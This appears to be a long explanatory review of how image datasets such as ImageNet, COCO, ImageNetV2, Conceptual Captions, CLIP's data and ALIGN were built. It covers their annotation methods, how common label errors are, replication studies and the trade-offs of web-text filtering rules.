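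The organisers avoided this by choosing synsets so that none was an ancestor of another. For the 2010 contest they drew synsets at random and then removed obscure ones by hand. They changed 321 classes in 2011, when the contest added the task of locating objects in the picture, and dropped classes such as "New Zealand beach" that have no clear location. In 2012 they replaced another 90 classes with dog breeds, to test whether programs could make fine distinctions. The list has not changed since. It has 120 dog breeds (12% of all classes) and only three classes of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

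The 1,281,167 training images came from ImageNet, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. For testing, the organisers gathered new images using the same queries and voting. They randomly split these into 50,000 validation images, which researchers use to compare models during development, and 100,000 test images with secret labels.

The rule about ancestors removes only one kind of overlap. A dog and a sofa are unrelated in WordNet but often appear in the same photograph, and each image still has a single label. The organisers therefore let programs submit several guesses for each image and scored only the best one.

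### Boxes and outlines in PASCAL VOC and COCO

ImageNet's makers chose to collect one simple fact about each of a very large number of images, while other teams collected more detail about fewer images. PASCAL VOC, a series of datasets and contests that ran from 2005 to 2012, had only 20 classes and was annotated in-house rather than by crowd workers. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) reports that PASCAL VOC had 11,000 images with over 27,000 bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn tightly around single objects. Almost 7,000 of those objects also had a detailed outline.

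The ImageNet team later added boxes to about 40% of the challenge's training images. Voting works poorly for this task because drawing a box takes much longer than answering a question, so paying several people to draw the same one is expensive. Instead, one worker drew a box, a second checked that it fitted, and a third checked whether any object still lacked a box. Russakovsky and colleagues tested the method on 200 images from each of ten classes. Every object had a box in 97.9% of the images, and 99.2% of the boxes were accurate.

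COCO went further, with an outline around each of 2.5 million objects in 328,000 images. Lin and colleagues wanted everyday scenes, so they searched Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car", because a search for "dog" alone tends to return neat portraits of dogs. Annotation then had three stages:

- **Naming the categories.** Eight workers looked at each image. To save time they first answered for broad groups such as animals, and went on to cats and dogs only if the answer was yes. This took about 20,000 hours.
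- **Marking each object.** Eight workers put a cross on every object of a given category, up to ten per image. This took about 10,000 hours.
- **Drawing outlines.** One worker traced each object, at a rate of over 22 hours per 1,000 objects. Workers first had to pass a training task for the category, and only about one in three did. Three to five others then judged each outline, and poor ones went back to be redone.

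In COCO's first stage, a category counted as present if at least one of eight workers reported it, which is nearly the reverse of ImageNet's rule. Suppose each worker has a 50% chance of noticing a small cup at the back of a kitchen. All eight would miss it about 0.4% of the time, while a rule requiring five of them to agree would miss it 64% of the time. Counting a single report produces more false reports, but workers in the later stages could remove those. ImageNet had enough candidate images that it could lose some good ones, but COCO's makers wanted every object in each image labeled, so a missed cup would leave an error in the dataset.

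*Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) converts these figures into 122.4 seconds per object: 28.8 for naming, 14.4 for marking and 79.2 for the outline. With a box instead of an outline, the total would be about 50 seconds.

At these rates, COCO took about 85,000 hours, or roughly 15 minutes per image, not counting the checks on outlines. For ImageNet, three votes on each of 160 million candidates at the planned two images a second would take about 67,000 hours, or 17 seconds per image kept. Workers were probably slower than that, so the two projects may have used similar amounts of labour, although ImageNet has over 40 times as many images.

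## Errors in human-checked labels, and attempts to repeat the process

ImageNet's workers checked images against one class at a time, but a model tested on ImageNet has to pick the best of 1,000 class names for each image. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, trace many of the dataset's errors to this difference. They show a photograph labelled "church" that could just as well be a "monastery", and a dog labelled "American Staffordshire terrier" that could be a "Staffordshire bull terrier"; all four are ImageNet classes.

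Suppose a search for one terrier breed returns 100 pictures, of which 60 show the breed, 15 show a similar breed and 25 show something else. Workers who can't tell the two breeds apart will discard the 25 but leave the search engine's confusions between the breeds uncorrected, so a fifth of the remaining 75 labels will be wrong. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and non-expert checkers would miss the same confusions. A precision of 99.7% on whether a picture matches a given label is therefore compatible with far more errors on which label fits the picture, which is the question a model has to answer.

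A label can also be right but incomplete. To measure how often this happens, Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 images from the validation set, ten per class. They combined each image's original label with the top five predictions from each of ten models, which gave about 14 candidate labels per image. Crowd workers answered the original yes-or-no question for every candidate and often said yes to several labels that could not all be true of the same object. The researchers kept the labels with the most support, usually fewer than five per image, and asked new workers to pick one label for each distinct object and name the main object.

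Tsipras and colleagues found objects from two or more classes in 2,156 of the images. Some classes, such as convertibles and car wheels, nearly always appear together. In almost a third of the images with several objects, the label did not name the object that workers considered the main one. Models still predicted the label much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random, so they must have learned something about which object ImageNet tends to name. Their accuracy was over ten percentage points lower on images with several objects than on the rest, but the gap nearly vanished when the researchers accepted the name of any object in the picture.

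### Checking the labels again

Other teams have relabelled some or all of the 50,000 validation images, on which most papers report accuracy. The most thorough attempt is ReImageNet, from August 2026. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) compares it with several earlier attempts.

Experts can tell apart similar species that crowd workers confuse. In 2015, Van Horn and colleagues, who were building a bird dataset with birdwatchers, reported that at least 4% of ImageNet's bird labels were wrong. They also found that one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels.

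In 2020, Beyer and colleagues relabeled the whole validation set. Several models proposed classes for each image, and people accepted or rejected each proposal. They accepted more than one class for 14.9% of the images and none for about 6%. This method, known as ReaL, misses any correct class that no model proposed.

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues checked only the 5,440 images whose labels a program had flagged as suspect, using a trained model's predictions. Crowd workers compared each original label with the model's alternative. By Volkov and colleagues' count, the workers chose the original label for 2,554 images, the alternative for 1,398, both for 597 and neither for 891. The original label was therefore wrong for 2,289 images, or 4.6% of the validation set. The true figure must be higher, because nobody checked the unflagged images.

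### How ReImageNet's annotators worked

Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, instead of hiring crowd workers. None was an expert on wildlife, though some knew a lot about dogs, cars or geology. They worked through the classes in 97 groups of related classes, so that easily confused ones usually came up together.

Before labelling a group, the annotators looked at what its images showed and wrote a definition of each class. Some classes had drifted far from their WordNet meaning. "Tiger cat" contains striped tabbies, tigers and oncillas, which are small wild cats. The class "ear, spike, capitulum" is supposed to show spikes of grain, but most of its images show corn. In such cases the team preferred to keep the images and change the name or definition of the class. More of the original labels would be wrong under WordNet's definitions.

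The annotators then drew a box around each object from any of the 1,000 classes. An object detector suggested up to five boxes per image, and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, listed 20 likely classes with example pictures. For difficult animals, the annotators consulted iNaturalist, a website with expert-verified photographs. One snake was labeled "Saharan horned viper", but a reverse image search led to a wildlife biologist in Utah. This indicated that the snake was a sidewinder, a North American species that looks almost the same.

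The team had expected to write its rules once, but the annotators kept finding cases the rules did not cover, such as whether a toy gun is a gun or a face in a mirror is a face. The team added tags for toys and drawings, for reflections, and for objects identifiable only by reading text in the picture. At first the annotators had to mark every object, including some only a few dozen pixels across that they could recognise only by zooming in and guessing from the scene. The labels therefore depended on how hard each annotator looked, so the team limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight.

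In a second pass, still under way when Volkov and colleagues published their results, annotators review the images under the final rules and see suggestions from multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had tried this in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, using images where GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators. Annotators saw the competing answers without their sources, and in about half of the cases they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. Both the trained annotators and the model had thus made many mistakes on the hardest images.

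### How many labels are wrong

ReImageNet reports that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect. This includes the 3.8% of images that show no object from any of the 1,000 classes, the 5.5% whose only valid label is a different class, and the 2.8% that have several valid labels, none of which is the original. Of all images, 33.3% have more than one valid label. That leaves 57% of the validation set with a single valid label that matches the original.

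| Work | Images judged | Method | Original label wrong | Several valid labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Horn and colleagues, 2015 | Bird classes | Experts | At least 4% | Not measured |
| Tsipras and colleagues, 2020 | 10,000 | Crowd workers chose among labels from models | 15–18% | 21.6% |
| Beyer and colleagues, 2020 | 50,000 | People accepted or rejected classes from models | 15–16% | 14.9% |
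| Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 | 5,440 flagged by a program | Crowd workers compared two labels | At least 4.6% of the full set | 597 images |
| Volkov and colleagues, 2026 | 50,000 | Trained annotators drew boxes, with suggestions from models | 12% | 33.3% |

The range for Tsipras and colleagues depends on whether one counts the 316 images that ended up with no label. The share of images with several valid labels varies more than the share of errors, because it depends on how small an object annotators mark. Volkov and colleagues attribute their high figure to the early months, when annotators had to mark everything.

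The error rates are less certain than they look. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReaL with ReImageNet and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. By Guo's count, 15.7% of the labels are wrong according to ReaL and 11.1% according to ReImageNet, leaving out images on which ReImageNet's annotators were unsure. If $x$ is the percentage of labels that are wrong according to both, then

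$$(15.7-x)+(11.1-x)\approx 14$$

and $x$ is about 6.4. So roughly 6% of the labels are wrong by both standards, and about 20% are wrong by at least one. Some of the disagreement must come from mistakes in the new labels, and some from images that have no clear answer.

ReImageNet has other limits. All the annotators have a European background, which may matter for classes such as "abaya", a robe worn mainly by Muslim women. Suggestions from models may have influenced their labels. The annotators shared one table of definitions, so a mistake in a definition affects every image in that class. They relabelled only the validation set, but models learn from the training set, whose images differ somewhat.

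### What corrected labels do to model scores

With ReImageNet's labels, a prediction counts as correct if it matches any valid label, which by itself should raise scores. Volkov and colleagues tested ten models on the 48,114 images with at least one valid label. The multimodal language models gained most, with GPT-5.4 rising from 72.5% to 77.6% and Qwen3-VL from 71.0% to 77.0%. Models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2 points, and the best of them, EVA-02, stayed at about 91.4%.

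EVA-02 must have lost about as many points as it gained from the corrections, so it had often predicted ImageNet's wrong labels. It had probably learned these mistakes from similar ones in the training labels. On images whose only valid label matches the original, EVA-02 beat GPT-5.4 by 96.9% to 80.9%. On images whose only valid label differs from the original, GPT-5.4 led by 46.1% to 35.6%. Correcting the labels narrowed EVA-02's overall lead from 18.8 to 13.7 points.

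Kisel and colleagues had found larger gains, of up to 10.8 points, when they relabelled 625 of the classes. But they counted any answer as correct on the 4.3% of images without a valid label, which accounts for part of the gains. Volkov and colleagues left such images out.

### Building the test sets a second time

Relabelling corrects the labels but keeps the same images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the whole process of choosing images to see whether models would do as well on new ones. For a decade, researchers had compared models on the same test images and kept whatever scored best, so some of their progress might apply only to those images. This problem is called adaptive overfitting.

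For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew on Tiny Images again and kept the original mix of search terms. One took the role of the student labellers and picked about 9,000 candidates, following the original instruction sheet. Another took the role of the original CIFAR-10 researchers and removed unclear images. The final 2,000 images form CIFAR-10.1.

To build ImageNetV2, the researchers downloaded 208,145 candidate images from Flickr, the source of nearly all of ImageNet's validation images. They chose photographs from the period just after ImageNet's collection ended, because ImageNet might already have used up the best of the older ones. At least ten crowd workers judged each candidate, on pages of 48 images as in the original project. Each page included a few original validation images, so that the researchers could see how the same workers judged those. The researchers then sampled 10,000 images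 and, over 33 rounds, checked them by hand and replaced unsuitable ones. In one round they noticed that about half of their great white shark images showed statues or museum models.

Every model was less accurate on the new images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points, from 98.4% to 95.5% for the best model and from 83.3% to 67.9% for the weakest. On ImageNet, it fell by 11 to 14 points, and the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. When models were allowed five guesses per image, the best score fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

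The ranking of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, none of the 34 models moved more than four places. A straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old one, with both in percent:

$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad a_{\text{new}}=1.69\,a_{\text{old}}-72.7$$

$$\text{ImageNet:}\quad a_{\text{new}}=1.11\,a_{\text{old}}-20.2$$

By the first formula, a model with 90% accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test should get about 79.4% on the new one, and a model with 95% should get about 87.9%. A gain of 5 points on the old test therefore corresponds to about 8.5 points on the new one. Recent models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas they would have lost more if researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images. Recht and colleagues could not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on the new test by about the same amount.

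They also tested other explanations for the drop on CIFAR-10. Chance accounts for about one point in either direction. The near-duplicates in the old test set add only about 0.6 points to the score of a typical model with 93% accuracy. Adjusting one model's training settings raised its score on the new test set from 85.3% to 85.8%. A network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right 53.1% of the time at best, barely better than guessing.

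### How worker agreement changes the difficulty

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues had a measure of how readily people recognise a class in an image. The selection frequency is the share of workers who clicked on an image when looking for its class. If seven of ten workers select a picture as a goldfish, its selection frequency is 0.7. The researchers used it to draw three different test sets from the same candidates:

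| Version | Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of frequencies as the original images in each class | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Recht and colleagues had reviewed all three test sets by hand for wrong labels, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between the easiest and the hardest. Accuracy varied by about the same amount across all the neural networks they tested that came after AlexNet, a network from 2012. Requiring more workers to agree on a label therefore gives cleaner labels but also an easier test. The researchers did not establish why images that fewer workers agreed on are harder, though they suggest that small objects and unusual poses may be reasons.

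"ImageNetV2" usually refers to the MatchedFrequency version. Its 11.8-point drop is puzzling because the original validation images had almost the same average selection frequency, 0.71. Recht and colleagues concluded that models are very sensitive to small differences in how people select images.

### The statistical reply

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that the original ImageNet images and the new ones were not really matched. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select an image, and the right correction depends on where the image came from. ImageNet's images had already passed a vote, so a low count for one of them is probably an underestimate. Most of the new candidates from Flickr were poor, so a high count for one of those is more likely to be an overestimate.

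An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose people select clear images 90% of the time and doubtful ones 50% of the time, and that 80% of ImageNet images are clear but only 20% of the Flickr candidates are. One image from each source gets seven votes out of ten. A clear image has a 5.7% chance of getting exactly seven votes, and a doubtful one has an 11.7% chance. Given how common each type is in each source, the ImageNet image has a 66% chance of being clear, and the Flickr image has an 11% chance. Their expected true selection frequencies are 0.76 and 0.54, although they got the same number of votes.

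Engstrom and colleagues derive the size of the effect in a simplified model. If $p_1$ is the distribution of true frequencies in ImageNet and $p_{\text{Flickr}}$ the distribution among the candidates, the new test set has the distribution

$$\frac{n}{n+k}\,p_1+\frac{k}{n+k}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

where $n$ is the number of workers per image and $k$ is larger when images differ less from one another. With $k=4$ and ten workers, 29% of the new test set resembles the unfiltered candidates. With 40 workers that falls to 9%, but it never reaches zero.

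Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge every ImageNetV2 image and a sample of the original ones. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so people also found the new images harder to recognise. Both figures are higher than Recht and colleagues' 71% and 73%, perhaps because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers for quality. They also reanalysed the earlier votes to rule out the change of workers as the cause. When they matched images using five of those votes instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise were responsible.

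Matching the two sets by the new votes cut the drop by about half, from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Forty votes are still a little noisy, and a standard correction for this noise reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A more detailed statistical model gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. That last figure depends on assumptions about how the true frequencies are distributed, but the reduction to 5.7 does not. The remaining drop could come from overfitting or from other differences between the images.

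The reply does not explain the drop on CIFAR-10, where Recht and colleagues chose images by eye and did not match vote counts. They also had nine graduate students label the images that were hardest for models in each CIFAR-10 test set. The students scored an average of 0.8 points higher on the new images. With so few people and only 115 new images, this is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that the new images are harder for people.

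### Errors in test sets derived from ImageNet

Many other test sets use ImageNet's classes, its images or both. Volkov and colleagues estimated the errors in six of them from images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP 2, gave the same answer. On the ImageNet validation set, this shared answer was wrong 4.74% of the time according to the corrected labels. On ImageNetV2, it differed from the given label on 11.15% of 6,801 images. If the models are equally reliable on both sets, wrong labels must explain the excess:

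$$(0.1115-0.0474)\times 6{,}801\approx 436$$

Volkov and colleagues estimate that 4.4% of the labels in ImageNetV2 are wrong. The same method gives 5.8% for ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an earlier model misclassified, and 5.6% for ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. They call these figures lower bounds because the images on which their two models disagree may contain more errors. But the estimates could also be too high. Some of these sets are harder than ImageNet, so the two models may share more mistakes on them. Also, if a picture shows two objects, a model that names the unlabelled one is marked wrong on the derived set but not on the relabelled validation set.

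Test sets made of images that models get wrong risk collecting labelling errors, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong. Guo tested 66 models trained with ImageNet's labels on the validation set and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. According to ReImageNet, 61% of these had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. All 66 models failed on about one in five wrongly labelled images, but on only about one in 60 correctly labelled ones. Many of the other images they all got wrong showed several objects. Only 11% of the 1,892 images showed a single, correctly labelled object.

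ImageNet-Hard consists of images that CLIP misclassified in all 324 differently zoomed crops. About half of its 10,980 images come from ImageNet, and Guo found no correct label for 32% of those. One person labelled a sample of 200 from the other half without seeing the models' answers. Of the 143 images this person could decide on, 41% had a wrong label.

ImageNet-A has fewer errors. The same person found wrong labels on 10% of 140 images, with a margin of error from 5% to 16%, which is no worse than ImageNet. Another 60 images were too unclear to judge. To build ImageNet-A, people picked out clear pictures of single objects from the photographs that models got wrong, and this probably removed many of the errors.

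The effect of ImageNet-Hard's label errors on scores depends on the correction method. On the half of the dataset that comes from ImageNet, the best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when Guo accepted the corrected labels in addition to the old ones. When he accepted only classes that are in the picture, and left out images with none, it rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the model gained points on some images but lost them on others where it had matched a wrong label. The top ten models moved by at most two places in the ranking.

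Guo also tried to build a hard test set without label errors. He started with 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 models got wrong, and kept only the 444 whose original label is the sole valid one in both ReaL and ReImageNet. A separate group of 36 models averaged 22% accuracy on all 5,735 images and 44% on the 444, so even the correctly labelled images were hard.

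## Text from the web in place of labels

The time needed to check images by hand grows in step with the number of candidates. At the two images a second that ImageNet's team planned for, one person working without a break would need about two and a half years to look once at each of ImageNet's 160 million candidates. LAION-5B's makers started with 50 billion candidates. At the same speed, those would take

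$$\frac{50{,}000{,}000{,}000}{2}=25{,}000{,}000{,}000\ \text{seconds}\approx 790\ \text{years}$$

A workforce the size of ImageNet's, 49,000 people, could check every image once in about 140 hours of work each. At the US federal minimum wage, this would cost about $50 million, or about $150 million for three votes per image. The workers would only answer yes or no, so someone would still have to supply a candidate label for every image. Builders of larger datasets therefore turned to words that people had already attached to images for their own reasons.

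### Search data and hashtags

Like ImageNet, Google's JFT-300M uses labels from a fixed list, but a program assigned them. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm that combined signals from web pages, the connections between pages and feedback from users. The algorithm started with over a billion image-label pairs and kept 375 million labels on 300 million images. The list has 18,291 categories, including 5,720 types of vehicle.

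Sun and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the labels in JFT-300M are wrong. That is roughly 75 million labels, nearly 60 times the number of training images in the ImageNet challenge. Some errors came from matching words without regard to meaning, so that tortoise-shell glasses could be labelled "tortoise". They could not estimate how many correct labels were missing, but probably most were, since JFT-300M averages 1.26 labels per image, while a densely labelled set of 14,000 images that they used to monitor training averages about 37. They filled some of the gaps with a hierarchy of categories, which let them label every "apple" as a "fruit" too.

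Sun and colleagues first trained a model on JFT-300M to teach it general visual features (pretraining), then trained it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task (fine-tuning). A standard network scored 79.2% on ImageNet after pretraining on JFT-300M, compared with 77.5% when trained on ImageNet alone. Fine-tuning makes wrong labels in the pretraining data less harmful, because the model learns the final class names from cleaner data.

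Hashtags are another source of labels. People add them to help others find their photographs, so many describe what is in the picture. Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, trained models at Facebook on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images. They chose a list of hashtags, downloaded images with at least one of them, and used WordNet to merge synonyms such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos. They ignored any hashtag that was not on the list and did almost no other cleaning.

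Hashtags are unreliable labels. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) contrasts #cat, which describes a picture, with #repost, which does not, and notes that people leave out many tags that would apply. To test the effect of this noise, Mahajan and colleagues replaced some of the hashtags with random ones before training. Replacing 10% lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. These small drops are encouraging, but the hashtags were already noisy before the test, and Wei and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that random errors do less damage than human ones.

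After fine-tuning, Mahajan and colleagues' best model reached 85.4% on ImageNet, compared with 79.8% for models trained on ImageNet alone. They pretrained it on 940 million images, using about 1,500 hashtags chosen to match ImageNet's classes. On a version of ImageNet with 9,000 classes, a broader list of 17,000 hashtags did better by about 7 points, so a fixed list still limited what the models learned. Hashtags also don't show where things are in an image, and Instagram pretraining slightly worsened a model's ability to locate points on the human body.

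Other researchers could not repeat the work. Anyone can browse Instagram by hashtag, but Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot know exactly which images they used or download them in bulk. JFT-300M is not public either.

### Conceptual Captions

A sentence can describe colours, actions and relationships as well as name objects, and it isn't limited to a fixed list of labels. But much of the text attached to images is useless. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that in YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million Flickr photographs, many titles are camera file names and some descriptions are exposure settings. Only 15 million of the photographs had a title or description in natural English.

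In 2018, Google released *Conceptual Captions* (Sharma, Ding and colleagues, 2018), a strictly filtered collection of images and captions drawn from the alt-text of billions of web pages, to train programs that write captions. In a blog post with the same main title, Sharma and Soricut (2018) report that filtering over 5 billion candidate images from about a billion English pages left around 3.3 million pairs, a rejection rate of 99.94%.

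The shares removed at each stage come from *Creating Conceptual Captions*, Google AI's download page for the dataset. The last column applies these shares to 5 billion candidates.

| Stage | What the programs did | Share removed | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image rules | Checked size, shape, file format and adult content | Over 65% | 1.75 billion |
| Text rules | Removed keywords, hashtags, poor grammar, strong opinions and adult content | About 97% | 50 million |
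| Matching | Required a word in the text to match a label from an image classifier | About 60% | 21 million |
| Rewriting | Replaced or removed names, places and dates | About 20% | 17 million |
| Rare concepts | Kept only concepts with more than 100 mentions | Not given | 3.3 million |

By this arithmetic, the last stage removed about four-fifths of the pairs that reached it, unless the earlier stages removed more than the rounded figures suggest.

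The program rewrote captions to replace or remove words that a model cannot work out from the pixels. "Former Miss World Priyanka Chopra on the red carpet" became "actor on the red carpet", and "Crowd at a concert in Los Angeles" became "Crowd at a concert". The program discarded sentences that these changes left too short or inconsistent. Rewriting made captions easier to learn but also removed visible information. For example, "Italian cuisine" became "cuisine", although a plate of spaghetti looks different from a bowl of ramen.

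The rule on rare concepts left about 16,000 concepts in total. Google AI lists "baguette" among the dropped concepts, while the blog post lists it among those kept.

In 2021, largely the same Google team that built Conceptual Captions loosened its rules to make a larger dataset, CC12M, for pretraining. *Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) reports 12.4 million pairs and a precision, the share of sampled captions that human raters judged good, of 76.6%, compared with 90.3% for the original. By these figures, the number of good pairs rose from 3.0 to 9.5 million and the number of poor ones from 0.3 to 2.9 million. The new precision figure is rough because two people rated only 100 pairs.

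Changpinyo and colleagues also stopped rewriting most of the text. They still replaced people's names with a placeholder to protect privacy, which affected about a quarter of the captions. The looser rules let in many more mentions of unusual things. "Sumo" went from 1 to 661, and "jellyfish" from 456 to 2,901.

### CLIP's half a million queries

OpenAI chose pairs for CLIP by looking for particular words in the text. Its team first made a list of 500,000 queries from four sources:

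- every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia
- two-word phrases whose words appear together much more often than chance would predict
- the names of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume
- any WordNet synsets not already on the list

The team then searched for pairs whose text contained one of these queries and included up to 20,000 pairs per query. CLIP learned from the whole text of each pair, whereas Tiny Images had used the search term as the label. A query for "crane" could therefore bring in "a crane lifting steel beams" and "a crane wading in a marsh" without giving both images the same label.

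The limit of 20,000 pairs per query kept common words from dominating the dataset. If every query had reached it, the dataset would have contained 10 billion pairs. It contained 400 million, an average of 800 per query if each pair counted towards only one. Most queries must therefore have fallen far short of the limit, which mattered only for common words. The balance was approximate, since a pair found with "beach" could also show a dog.

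*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* states only that the pairs came from a variety of publicly available sources on the internet. OpenAI did not name the websites, publish the query list or explain how it chose 20,000 pairs when more were available. It also did not release the pairs, so outsiders cannot measure how many texts fit their images. A later project, MetaCLIP, tried to reconstruct the collection method.

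### ALIGN and the rules in detail

Google's ALIGN was trained in much the same way as CLIP, but on 1.8 billion image-text pairs. Jia, Yang and colleagues describe it in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021). They collected English alt-text by the method used for Conceptual Captions but skipped most of the cleaning. They do not report how many candidates their remaining rules removed. The table compares the main rules.

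| Rule | Conceptual Captions | CC12M | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | Over 400 pixels | Over 400 pixels | Shorter side over 200 pixels |
| Longer side divided by shorter side | At most 2 | At most 2.5 | Under 3 |
| Required parts of speech | Noun, determiner and preposition | Noun and determiner | None |
| Cut-off for a rare word | 5 uses | 20 uses | Outside the 100 million most common words and word pairs |
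| Text must match a classifier's label | Yes | Yes | No |

Size rules remove icons, buttons and thumbnails, along with any good photograph that a website shows at a small size. The right minimum depends on how people will use the dataset. *WIT* (2021), which describes a collection of Wikipedia images unrelated to CLIP's dataset of the same name, uses a minimum of 100 pixels. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) requires at least 1,024 pixels on each side for its dataset, which is meant for training image generators.

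Shape rules remove banners and dividing lines, but also panoramas and tall, narrow pictures of towers. The Re-LAION-Caption rule is much stricter than the others, with a maximum aspect ratio of about 1.5. An ordinary 3:2 photograph just passes, but a 16:9 widescreen image does not.

ALIGN's texts must have between 3 and 20 words. The minimum removes texts such as "image" or "home page", but it also removes "red fox" and "Eiffel Tower". The maximum removes long lists of keywords, but also the detailed descriptions a careful author might write for blind readers. CC12M allows up to 256 words. *Chitrakshara* (2026), which describes a dataset for Indian languages, sets a minimum of five words for its captioned images. That minimum is probably stricter in Tamil than in Hindi, because Tamil often expresses in one word what takes several in other languages.

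Grammar rules are another way to remove keyword lists, which often have many nouns and few small words such as "the" or "on". These rules can also reject clear descriptions. "Hand holding a fresh mangosteen", a caption in CC12M, would have failed the original rule because it has no preposition. The word "mangosteen" does not appear in Conceptual Captions.

A related test measures how often a text repeats itself. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) defines the unique-token ratio as

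$$\frac{\text{number of different words}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

and discards texts below a threshold. "Cheap shoes running shoes red shoes" has four different words out of six, a ratio of 0.67. A long, well-written description can also have a low ratio, because it repeats words such as "the" and "a".

Rare-word rules filter out random strings of letters and database codes. ALIGN rejects any text that contains even one rare word, so it can discard an accurate caption because of a misspelling or an unusual surname. Scientific names of little-known species can cause the same problem, although ALIGN's list of 100 million accepted words and word pairs is long enough to include many of them.

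Jia and colleagues also discarded any text shared by more than 10 images, such as "1920x1080", "alt_img" and "cristina". This rule has a serious side effect, because short, accurate captions for common scenes are also likely to appear with more than 10 images. *The Devil is in the Details* describes a more careful approach, which was to collect texts that appeared over 1,000 times and remove only the meaningless ones. A similar rule in ALIGN removes images with more than 1,000 different texts. Many of these are probably generic pictures that websites reuse, but a famous painting could also have that many texts.

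Lists of banned words are easy to apply but don't account for context. The *WIT* rules remove alt-text that contains "icon", which would include a description of a Byzantine icon. *Chitrakshara* removes images associated with words such as "video" and "chapter", and it looks for obscene words even inside longer words. If "sex" is on the list, it would remove a photograph of a village in Essex, along with the whole document containing it.

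All these rules apply to the image or the text separately. Conceptual Captions and CC12M also check that the two are related, by running an image classifier and looking for its labels in the text. This check rejects good pairs when the classifier doesn't recognise the object or labels it with a different word from the text, and it can accept a poor pair because of one shared word, as with a picture of a dog and the text "the best food for your dog".

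### Three invented pairs

The table applies the rules to three made-up examples. It assumes that the classifier recognises the main object in each picture.

| Image and text | Conceptual Captions | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph of a dog, 1,200 by 800 pixels, with "A dog playing on the beach". Another 40 images have the same text. | Keeps it | Rejects it, because more than 10 images share the text |
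| A mountain panorama, 2,400 by 900 pixels, with "The Matterhorn at sunrise from across the lake" | Rejects it, because the ratio is 2.67 | Keeps it |
| A photograph of an armchair, 800 by 600 pixels, with "Click here for the full list of our opening hours". Five other images have the same text. | Rejects it, because the text does not mention a chair or furniture | Keeps it |

ALIGN's rules reject the best of the three captions and keep the useless one, though they would have rejected that one too if the shop had used it on 11 images instead of six. The Conceptual Captions rules keep the best caption and reject the useless one, but they also reject the panorama, which would fail even CC12M's looser limit. *Sieve* (2024) notes that rules on image size, shape and text length reduce noise but can also limit diversity.

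### Whether quantity makes up for noise

To test their approach, Jia and colleagues trained the same model on Conceptual Captions and on random samples of ALIGN's data. One test measured how often the model ranked a correct caption first for a COCO image. The other measured how often an ImageNet validation image had the same label as the training image the model ranked most similar to it.

| Training data | Correct caption ranked first | Same ImageNet label |
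|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, 3 million pairs | 18.9% | 48.7% |
| ALIGN, 3 million pairs | 8.1% | 41.3% |
| ALIGN, 6 million pairs | 15.8% | 47.9% |
| ALIGN, 12 million pairs | 23.8% | 51.4% |

With equal numbers of pairs, the strictly cleaned Conceptual Captions data was clearly better than ALIGN's. ALIGN's data gave better results at four times the size, and the full ALIGN dataset, which is more than 500 times the size of Conceptual Captions, brought the model to 55.4% and 69.3%. Strict cleaning improved the average pair but discarded so many pairs that the smaller dataset gave worse results.

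The gains shrink as the data grows. A random tenth of ALIGN's data, about 180 million pairs, gave 52.0% and 68.8%. The remaining 1.6 billion pairs added only half a point on ImageNet, and a smaller model also gained little from them. A team that can train on only a few million pairs would do better with clean ones. The experiment compared only two extremes, so moderate filtering of ALIGN's data might have worked better still.

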